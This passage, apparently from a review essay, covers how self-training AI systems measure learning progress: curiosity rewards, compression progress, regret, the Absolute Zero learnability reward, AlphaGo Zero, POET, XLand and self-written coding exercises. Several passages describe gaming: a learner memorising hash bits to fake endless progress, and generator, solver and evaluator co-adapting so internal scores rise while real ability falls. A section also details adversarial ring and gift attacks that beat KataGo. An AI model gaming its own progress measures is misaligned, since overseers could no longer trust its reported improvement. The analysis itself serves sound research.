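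An agent rewarded for prediction error will watch plain static or a television that keeps switching to arbitrary channels, though neither helps it learn. Static fails the newness test of Hughes and colleagues. The switching channels pass that test but are not learnable, because the earlier channels give no clue to the next one.

An agent can also get stuck in front of something orderly that it cannot understand. Burda and colleagues note that a weak learning method, too small a model or hidden information can cause this.

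### Measuring improvement

Schmidhuber's remedy, from 1991, was to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself. The 2008 paper puts this in terms of data compression:

progress = C(old program, history) − C(new program, history)

C is the number of bits a program needs to reproduce everything the learner has observed so far. Suppose a learner needs 8,000 bits to record a month of tide heights, then notices that they follow the moon and needs only 3,000. Its reward is the 5,000 bits it saved. It gets no reward for observing a dark room, which it can already describe in a few bits, or static, which no program can shorten. The learner must compare the old and new programs on the same history, since otherwise an easier stretch of data would look like learning.

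Compression progress avoids the noisy television problem but takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to run both programs on its whole past each time it computes a score. The reward may also come long after the actions that led to it. Schmidhuber left finding a measure that needs less computation to future work. Compression progress also rewards useful and useless regularities alike. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

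Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, made the idea practical for robots that can do several things. If a robot tries to grip an object, which it predicts badly, and then follows a moving light, which it predicts well, its average error drops. It seems to have learned something, but it has only changed activity. A robot that earned reward for such drops would keep switching back and forth. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore sort the robot's experiences into regions of similar situations, and measure progress within each one:

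progress in a region = mean error 15 predictions ago − mean error now

Each mean covers roughly 25 predictions, which reduces the effect of chance. The robot starts with a single region and splits it when the region contains too many examples, so nobody has to define gripping and watching as separate activities.

This still measures how well the robot predicts. For a learner that solves problems, the natural equivalent is a change in competence, meaning its current success rate on a kind of task minus its earlier rate. That is close to what people usually mean by progress, but it has two weaknesses. It measures only past improvement, so a learner on a plateau scores zero even if a little more practice would bring a breakthrough. It can also reward a learner twice for the same skill, if the learner forgets that skill while practising another and then relearns it. Oudeyer and colleagues gave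 each region its own predictor partly to prevent such forgetting, but a language model normally uses one set of weights for everything.

These results are old, but researchers are still refining the measures. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several of them on a grid of 900 cells, each showing the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the learnable half of the grid, each cell always shows the same picture, while cells in the other half show a random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested how well each agent could predict the pictures in the learnable half.

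| What the agent earned reward for | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

An agent that guessed "half black, half white" for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. It moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. Rewarding one-step improvement helped a lot, but still did worse than random wandering because a single before-and-after comparison is so noisy.

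The best practical method used this formula:

reward = current error − error expected at the end of training

A second network estimates the last term as the agent explores. This is easier than predicting the pictures, because the network only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict. After 400 steps, its estimate was within 5% of the true noise level of the random cells. The estimate also includes any error that this particular model could never remove, so the agent learns to avoid material that is too hard for it as well as material that is random. However, the test was small, and the open grid favored random wandering because nothing stopped the agent from drifting into the learnable half.

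### Regret

Another approach compares the learner with a better performer. Regret is the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's own. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used it to generate mazes and other training environments. Since nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly made maze, they trained a second agent to stand in for it:

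regret = U(second agent) − U(learner)

A learner and a second agent attempt the same mazes, which a third program designs. The designer's reward is the regret, which is the second agent's score minus the learner's, so it does best with mazes that the second agent can solve and the learner cannot yet. A designer rewarded whenever the learner does badly will wall off the goal, but this one earns nothing by doing so because both agents score zero.

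In practice, Dennis and colleagues subtracted the learner's average score over several tries from the second agent's best score. They found that this made the reward less noisy and better encouraged hard but solvable mazes. Using the best score also means that a lucky try by the second agent counts as skill.

Regret shows that a better score is possible, but not that this learner can reach it. It also depends heavily on the second agent, because if both agents have the same weaknesses, regret is zero even when both have much to learn. This matters for a system beyond human ability, because the only better performer it could compare itself with would be another version of itself.

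### Success rate and the Absolute Zero reward

In self-play with language models, success rates have largely taken the place of these older measures. They are easy to compute, because the training produces several attempts at each task anyway. Zhao and colleagues define the learnability reward in *Absolute Zero* as the improvement they expect in the model after it trains on a task. What their system actually computes is a substitute. It lets the solver attempt the task several times, takes the share s of attempts that succeed, and pays the proposer:

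reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and otherwise 1 − s

According to the paper's text, tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but under the formula they do not. The table compares the formula with p(1 − p), the variance of a right-or-wrong result, using eight attempts as an example and the measured share as p.

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero reward | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
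| 2 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is highest for a task that the solver gets right in only one of eight attempts. This reward is seven times that for a task solved in seven of the eight, whereas p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, gives both tasks the same score. A single success is also the most likely to be a fluke.

Chance brings the formula somewhat closer to the paper's description. A proposer cannot choose how many attempts will succeed. It can only write a task with some underlying success rate p, and if the task is very hard, all the attempts may fail and the reward is zero. Averaged over this luck, the reward for a task with n attempts is

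(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the best p falls to about 6%. So as more attempts make the measured success rate more accurate, the highest average reward goes to harder tasks. By contrast, p(1 − p) is highest at p = 1/2 regardless of the number of attempts.

The reward of zero at both ends is also partly a design choice. When training compares attempts at the same problem, the model cannot learn from a task it always solves. Zhao and colleagues instead compared each attempt with the average for all tasks of the same type, so attempts at such a task can still score above average and affect training.

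It is unclear how much the formula's shape matters. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, so that the learnability reward had no effect on it, the model's final average fell by only 1.4 points. Both formulas also rely on success rates, which cannot show whether practice would make a task easier.

### A model's opinion and held-out tests

A learner could also have a language model rate whether a task is worth doing, and use the rating as the reward without attempting the task. Hughes and colleagues cite *OMNI* (2023), short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", as an argument for using language models to judge what is new and learnable. Because these models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, they can predict fairly well what people find interesting. They could filter out a thousand trivial variations of one exercise even if the success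 rate on each was ideal.

A judge that has learned human taste is also limited by it. If human-designed tasks are the wrong kind for a system more intelligent than people, the judge may well give higher scores to that same kind. Language models now routinely judge answers to open-ended questions, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that their scores are still proxies for the intended goal.

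The most direct evidence of general improvement is a gain on held-out tests, which are tasks that the learner never trains on:

gain = average of (score after − score before) over the held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues tested their finished models on mathematics and programming problems that people had written. Their system wrote its own exercises, but the evidence that these exercises improved the models came from the human-written tests. The system's reward for proposing exercises did not include gains on those tests.

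Using held-out tests as a reward would be difficult. A test score that rises after training on 10,000 exercises does not show which exercises helped. If the system kept whatever raised the score, it would also gradually adapt to those particular tests, and they would no longer work as held-out tests.

### One task under every measure

The measures give very different results on some tasks. For example, a learner might be asked to read a short text and state the first bit of the text's cryptographic hash without running any code. The hash is a string of bits that a fixed, public procedure computes from the text, and the procedure's designers try to leave no usable pattern connecting the two. The right answer never changes, and anyone with a computer can check it. A learner that cannot do the long calculation in its head can only guess, and it will be right half the time.

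| Measure | Result for a learner that guesses | Does it favour more practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (squared, predicting 0.5) | 0.25 every time | Yes |
| Compression progress | 0 | No |
| Change in success rate on new texts | about 0 | No |
| Regret against a program that computes the hash | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| Regret against another guesser's best of four tries | 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44 | Yes |
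| p(1 − p) | 0.25, the maximum | Yes |
| Absolute Zero reward, eight attempts | about 0.5 on average | Yes |
| A language model's opinion | depends on the model | Probably not, if it recognises a hash |
| Gain on held-out mathematics tests | about 0 | No |

The success rate is one half, where p(1 − p) is highest, but the learner gains nothing. Eight guesses almost always include both right and wrong ones, so the training recipe produces a strong signal. That signal can only make the model favour 0 for some texts and 1 for others, which doesn't help with the next text. Mixed results are necessary for learning under that recipe, but not sufficient.

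The regret measure fails for a different reason in each of its two rows. The program that computes the hash is better than the learner, but the learner has no practical way to catch up with it. The other guesser is no better than the learner, but it appears better because the formula compares its best try with the learner's average, and it has a 15 in 16 chance of being right at least once in four tries. This bias would be much smaller in a long maze, where luck rarely leads to the goal.

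When a learner practises predicting a bit of a text's hash, its measured progress is near zero only if the second test uses new texts. If the test repeats a text it practised on, the learner can remember the bit, and its success rate will rise from 50% to 100%. A learner that chose tasks by this kind of progress could memorise one hash bit after another and appear to improve forever.

A progress score applies only to a particular learner with its present methods, so a score of zero does not prove that a task is unlearnable, either. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which look random to any simple statistical method although a very short program generates all of them. The same is true of the hash. If a learner worked out the procedure and followed it reliably, it could compress a million hash bits into one short program, and its success rate would jump to 100%. Until then it would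 show no progress.

### The price of measuring directly

If success rates can mislead, the system could instead measure how much practising a task changes performance. It would copy the model, test the copy, train it on the task, test it again on new examples of the same kind, and record the difference. To compare 1,000 candidate tasks fairly, it would need 1,000 separate training runs, each from a fresh copy, because practising one task changes the model.

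The tests also have to be large. The standard error of a success rate, its typical distance from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n attempts. With eight attempts and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such tests is 25 points. If training raises the true rate from 50% to 55%, the system needs 800 attempts before training and 800 after for the gain to be twice the standard error of the difference. Detecting a one-point gain by the same standard takes 20,000 attempts before and 20,000 after, or 40 million attempts to test 1,000 candidate tasks. In a large training run, a single task probably changes the success rate by less than one point.

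Small tests do more harm when the learner uses them to choose tasks. Suppose it attempts each of 1,000 tasks like the hash eight times before training and eight times after. None of these tasks can teach it anything, but by luck alone the number of correct answers will rise by at least two in about 227 of them and by at least four in about 38. A learner that picks the largest measured gains will pick those 38, and their apparent gain of 50 points or more will disappear when it tests them again.

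The usual way to save effort is to pool results from similar tasks. Oudeyer and colleagues average over similar situations, and Bhaskara and Wang use a network that applies what it learns about one grid cell to neighbouring cells. Both methods make the estimate of progress less noisy, but they depend on a good measure of similarity. That is easier to find on a grid than among programming exercises, where two programs that look almost the same can differ greatly in difficulty.

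Even a perfect measurement of progress on one task is weak evidence of general ability, because the learner may have memorised an answer, found a trick that works only there, or become worse at something else. Bhaskara and Wang argue that the learner should measure its improvement across everything it has met so far, but computing this exactly would require it to retest its whole history after every step. Their experiment used only a tiny grid, yet its 35,000 steps would require more than 600 million tests. They derived their formula as an approximation that is practical to compute. The formula depends on estimates of how much error will remain after training, and nobody has shown that such estimates are possible for the skills of a large language model.

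### Who tests the tests?

A held-out test stops showing improvement once a learner answers nearly every question correctly, so the learner then needs harder tests. If people cannot write them, the learner must write them itself and judge whether they are any good.

If a learner scores 40% on one test it wrote and 60% on the next, it may have become more capable, but the second test may also be easier, or the answer key may contain the learner's own mistakes. Schmidhuber's rule about using the same data removes the difference in difficulty. The learner can keep a frozen copy of its earlier self and give both versions the same test. If the new version scores higher, an easier test can't be the reason.

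An independent verifier can deal with the faulty answer key. In some fields, a learner can even write reliable tests far beyond its own ability, such as factoring the product of two large primes. Schmidhuber describes a 1997 system that also relied on outside checking. Two competing programs proposed small computational experiments and bet on the results. The system ran each experiment, and the loser's stake went to the winner. Neither program could gain for long by betting on noise such as a coin toss, since both would win equally often. But the programs bet only when they disagreed, so the method could not expose a mistake that both made.

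Neither a frozen copy nor a verifier can establish that a test measures anything worthwhile. A learner could get steadily better at factoring numbers, or at a puzzle it invented, with correct answers and fair comparisons throughout. To call this progress, it would also need a standard for choosing between tests. If it wrote that standard itself, it would still have to establish that the standard favors worthwhile tests.

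Hughes and colleagues avoid a version of this circularity in their definition of open-endedness. They require the observer to fix how it scores predictions in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's output, make up a series that it finds both new and learnable, and declare the system a success. They compare this to a student who judges a stack of research papers by inventing a line of research instead of reading them. A learner that rewrites its tests based on its own results risks doing something similar.

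Yang and colleagues recommend separately evaluating the model's capability, how faithfully the feedback reflects the intended goal, and the quality of the tasks. They warn that the model, the task generator and the evaluator can adapt to one another, so that internal scores rise while performance by independent standards stagnates or falls. A single internal score would not reveal this, because all three parts affect that score.

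An independent test can reveal a faulty measure of progress even if the test is easier than the learner's own work. If a system reports steady gains on problems it wrote but gets worse at older problems that people can still check, its measure is probably faulty. Good results on the older problems are weaker evidence, because they show that the system has kept its earlier abilities but not that its new ones are real.

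## Evidence from games and simulated worlds

In board games, the rules determine who has won and the learner cannot change them, so a system that teaches itself always has an independent check on its results. Using that check, programs have surpassed the best human players without studying any human games. Researchers have also built simulated worlds in which the terrain or the goal changes along with the learner, so that people design less of each task.

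### Learning Go from the rules

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved by playing against itself (self-play). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the imitation. It began with random moves and learned only through self-play, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). People gave it the rules and a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and they designed its neural network and search.

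The network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result. A search then uses these outputs to try out 1,600 continuations, and the moves it tries most often get the highest values in a second set of probabilities, π. Because the search looks ahead, π usually favours stronger moves than p does. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

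(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The squared part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner, and the sum pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5% and the search gives it 60%. Training raises the 5% towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better guess.

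After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, although that version had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Master had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

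Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate experts. It predicted expert moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

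In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) write that its method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is true of human examples, which the program never saw, but people still chose the game and defined winning. Master, an earlier program, had also surpassed people even though it learned from human examples.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then used almost the same method for three games. They trained a separate copy of their program, AlphaZero, for each game, starting from random play. The training times are short partly because 5,000 specialised processors generated games in parallel.

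| Game | Training time needed to overtake an earlier program | Opponent in the final match | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on human experts' knowledge to judge positions. AlphaZero looked at about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish looked at 70 million, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine.

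### Why the task kept teaching

The argument that human tasks run out assumes that people set a task's difficulty. In self-play, people set only the rules, and the difficulty depends on the opponent. A player facing an equally strong copy of itself wins about half the time, whether both are beginners or both are far better than any person. Win-or-lose results vary most at this success rate.

AlphaGo Zero would have stopped learning much sooner against a fixed opponent. It won every game in its match with the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. If it had trained only against that program, with wins and losses as its only feedback, it would have had almost nothing left to learn from.

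A success rate near one half is not enough by itself, as the example of guessing hash bits showed. Go differs because better moves win more games and the search can find better moves than the network would choose alone. People did not need to know those moves to set the task. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had written successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn it.

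Winning at Go is therefore a human-designed task from which AI learned to play far beyond human level. This disproves the general claim that a system more capable than people can learn little from the tasks they set. The claim might still hold for tasks whose difficulty people fix, such as a list of mathematics problems. Learning from a competitive game can also end, but at perfect play rather than human level. Many players believe that perfectly played chess is a draw. If they are right, two perfect players would draw every game and have nothing left to learn.

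This training produces narrow skills. AlphaZero had to start from random play for each game. Hughes and colleagues argue that this kind of self-play cannot, by itself, lead to science or technology that combines insights from different fields.

### Terrains that change with the walker

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, similarly argue that two players will not learn to write poetry or invent mathematics however long they compete at Go, because the environment is fixed. The POET algorithm therefore creates new environments while it trains agents to cope with them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and the environments are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground.

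POET starts with one walker on flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. It makes new terrains by randomly changing the numbers that describe existing ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own terrain.
3. It regularly tries the walkers on one another's terrains, and replaces a walker if another one does better there.

A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230. POET makes variants of a terrain only once the walker paired with it reaches a score of 200. It accepts a variant only if the variant's starting walker scores between 50 and 300, which filters out terrains that are too hard or too easy. Among the variants that pass, POET gives priority to those that differ most from earlier terrains.

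The researchers then trained new walkers directly on terrains that POET had created and solved, using the same learning method and making five attempts at each terrain. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, all far below 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

The researchers also tested whether gradual training would fix this by training walkers on a series of terrains that became steadily more like the target. With the same computing budget as POET, this often worked for the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the harder ones. POET's advantage seems to come largely from moving walkers between terrains. Without these transfers, POET solved none of the hardest group of terrains.

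In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a terrain with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat ground, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. Nothing on flat ground required the walker to stand, and few people would think of adding obstacles to teach a robot to walk on a flat surface.

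The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers picked the targets from terrains POET had already solved. The comparison also tested only one learning method, with limited training, so a better method might solve the same terrains directly. But the results are good evidence that steadily increasing the difficulty of one task can be a poor way to learn to solve a hard one.

POET can vary only the terrain features its designers chose to describe. A short list of numbers, each with a maximum, sets the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The algorithm can widen a gap but cannot add a river or a moving platform. As Hughes and colleagues point out, progress has to level off once the walkers can solve every terrain the list allows. It could stop earlier if the remaining gaps were too wide for the walkers' legs. According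 to *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, the original also had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

### Billions of tasks in XLand

A far larger set of tasks postpones this limit. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combines a physical layout with a goal and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so AdA has to experiment. It gets several short trials at each task and can remember the earlier ones.

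XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The training pool combined 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games, giving 25 billion tasks. To select those with the most learning potential, a program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the gap between AdA's score and the best possible one, and trained AdA only on those. It replaced the lowest-regret task in the archive whenever a randomly drawn task had higher regret. AdA learned much more this way than from tasks chosen at random. The chosen tasks also became more complex over time, although the program did not select for complexity.

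On 30 new tasks written by people, AdA improved over repeated trials about as quickly as human players did. It failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never comes up in XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations worked very well on some tasks but could not make up for what was missing from the training tasks.

Larger agents did better, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also raised scores, more so for a larger agent than for a smaller one. But when Bauer and colleagues trained an agent with 265 million parameters from scratch, it did worse than one with 23 million. It overtook the smaller agent only when it began its training by learning from a small agent that the researchers had already trained. They also found that making agents larger helped less when the tasks were too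 simple.

According to Hughes and colleagues, AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network. They expect that with ten times as much computation, the agent would almost certainly stop being open-ended, meaning that people would no longer see new abilities they could learn from. Most of the tasks in AdA's training pool were still unused. Its main single-player run lasted 100 billion steps, and each trial takes at least 75, so it had time for at most 1.3 billion trials, enough to cover only about 5% of the pool even if it never repeated a task. Many of the unused tasks were probably too similar to ones it had already learned from.

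More recent work uses language models to build richer worlds. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), agents learn in environments written as computer programs, which improved results on a hard benchmark. Code can describe far more than a short list of terrain measurements can, but the simulator that runs it still limits what it can create. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes open-ended reinforcement learning as training without a predefined final objective, where agents must adapt to any situation "in the given domain", which people still choose.

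In all of these systems, a program can score each attempt by counting the final position in Go, measuring how far a walker travels, or checking whether an XLand goal is met. Attempts are also quick, so AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games in 40 days. Two copies of a system could compete to write the better economic policy, but no rule would settle which had won, and trying out each policy might take years. If a language model judged the contest instead, both copies could get better at pleasing the judge without writing better policies. Success in games shows that a system can learn to exceed human level without human examples, but not that the same method would work for a contest over economic policy.

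### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can leave serious weaknesses even when the rules settle who has won. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see or change the network's weights.

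The attacker first tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked that, the attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps per move, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

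The attacker plays Go so poorly that even amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. When KataGo lost to the attacker, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

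KataGo's training had not corrected this weakness over millions of games. When both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither is likely to set the trap, so the mistake rarely leads to a loss. Each new version can therefore beat the last even if the weakness remains.

Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in these games, can also hide the gap. They place every player on a single scale and predict results from the difference between two ratings. This works well for similar programs. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 and Master's of 4,858 imply that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87 games out of 100, and it won 89. But a single scale cannot fit a player that beats KataGo yet loses to amateurs, because KataGo beats professionals.

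KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds.

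| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Ring | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 65,536 | Larger ring | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | New form of ring | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. The attacker that beat the version trained for nine rounds needed less than 5% as much computation as that version did. But more search made this version harder to beat, so the training gave some protection.

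For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a very different one, a vision transformer. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks, so the original type of network is probably not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a player has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way. That fits the evidence, but playing against a different opponent did not fix the problem either. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers but still lost to a new kind of ring that people find no harder to defend against.

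## Language models that write their own exercises

A programming language allows a far wider range of exercises than Go, which has fixed rules, and a computer can still check the answers. Zhao and colleagues relied on this when they built the Absolute Zero Reasoner to test their proposal that a model should set its own tasks. One language model acts as both proposer, writing short Python programs, and solver, answering questions about them. A Python interpreter runs the programs to provide the correct answers.

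### From program to exercise

Each exercise starts from a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The system hides one of the three, and the solver has to supply it.

One program from the training sorts a list of numbers and adds them up with falling weights. In a list of four, it multiplies the smallest number by 4, the next by 3, then by 2 and by 1. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2 it gives 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20. A program like this can become three kinds of exercise:

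| Exercise | What the solver receives | What it must supply | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | The program and the list 3, 1, 4, 2 | 20 | Compares it with the output of the real run |
| Find an input | The program and the output 20 | Any list that gives 20 | Runs the program on the suggested list |
| Write the program | Five inputs with their outputs, and a description | A program | Runs it on inputs that the solver has not seen |

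When the solver has to find an input, it need not find the original one. A list containing only the number 20 also gives 20, so it counts as correct.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer receives six earlier exercises and instructions to write something different. It writes a program and an input. For the third kind of exercise, it receives an existing program and writes ten inputs and a description.
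2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it causes an error or returns nothing, if it uses a banned package, or if a second run gives a different output.
3. The solver attempts the accepted exercises. Eight attempts give the success rate, which determines the proposer's learnability reward.
4. Training adjusts the model's single set of weights, using the rewards from both roles.

The banned packages include some that could interfere with the computer and some whose results change from run to run, such as those for random numbers and dates. The list also includes Python's hashing packages, so the proposer can't easily write hash-guessing exercises, which earn a high learnability reward but teach nothing. It could still write out a hash procedure in full. Running a program twice catches most of the remaining randomness, but a program that gives an odd result once in a hundred runs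 would still pass about 98% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example program, which returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. Before training, the model wrote an initial stock of exercises. Each update then used 384 examples, 64 for each combination of role and exercise type. Half were proposals, so a full run of 500 updates involved about 96,000 proposals.

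The program with falling weights shows how an exercise moves through the loop. The proposer wrote ten lists for it and a description, and Python computed the outputs. The solver received five of the lists with their outputs, along with the description, which almost revealed the program by instructing the solver to sort the list, multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. The solver then checked the examples by hand and got the arithmetic wrong, giving 0 instead of 5 for the list containing only 5, and 13 instead of 17 for 1, 2, 2, 3. But the program it wrote was correct, and only the program is scored. If such a response scores above the average for its kind of exercise, training makes all of it more likely, including the faulty arithmetic. The same update also makes proposals that earned an above-average learnability reward more likely.

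### Results against human-written tasks

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the plain model and a "coder" version that had already had extra training on code. They tested both on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, all written by people. The overall score is the average of the coding and mathematics scores.

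| Model | Starting version | Human tasks used in training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Coder | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Plain | 57,000, mathematics and science | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | Instruction-tuned | 2,000, coding | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero | Plain | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Plain | 8,500, mathematics | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
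| AceCoder | Coder | 22,000, coding | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | Mathematics | 484,000, mostly mathematics | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The exercises Absolute Zero wrote for itself seem to have worked about as well as human ones. The version that started from the coder model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best rival trained on human tasks, by 1.8 points. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain model, and the version of Absolute Zero that started from the same model finished 1.8 points behind it. Among models that started from the coder, Absolute Zero beat AceCoder by 6.1 points, though AceCoder had practised only coding. The differences are also small, since solving six or seven more of the 30 problems in one year's AIME competition would raise the overall score by 1.8 points.

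In mathematics, models trained on human mathematics problems scored up to 45.8, compared with 39.1 for Absolute Zero, which never practised mathematics problems as such. Yet working on programs raised the coder version of Absolute Zero by 15.2 points, from 23.9 to 39.1. According to Zhao and colleagues, models trained on human coding tasks gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. Most of those models started from an instruction-tuned version that already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve, but the two that started from the coder still gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points.

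Alibaba trained its own instruction-tuned model from the same plain model, using about a million worked examples and 150,000 reinforcement-learning tasks. It scored 46.7 overall, almost exactly the same as the plain version of Absolute Zero.

Larger coder models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues find this trend encouraging, but it is weaker for the plain models, which gained 7.0 points at 7 billion parameters and, by the paper's benchmark scores, about 8 at 14 billion. The largest coder also began with a lower mathematics score than the 7-billion-parameter coder, so it had more room to improve.

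The method worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta. Absolute Zero raised its overall score by 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, while SimpleRL-Zoo's training on human tasks raised it by 4.5. Training on human tasks led to a larger gain even in coding, 5.2 points against 3.1. A weak model may get less out of the method because it relies on its existing skill both to write the exercises and to solve them.

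### How much the proposer's training mattered

If a model must learn to choose its own tasks, training the proposer should make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues tested this and other parts of the design on the plain 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 45.4 |
| Proposer receives no earlier exercises | 43.8 |
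| No exercises in writing a program | 43.8 |
| Only exercises in predicting the output | 43.3 |
| Model before training | 39.8 |

Training the proposer accounted for 1.4 of the 7.0 points of improvement. The model gained the other 5.6 even when the proposer was not rewarded for writing exercises at the right difficulty. That proposer still changed during the run, because it shares its weights with the solver. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on whatever exercises a competent model writes when asked.

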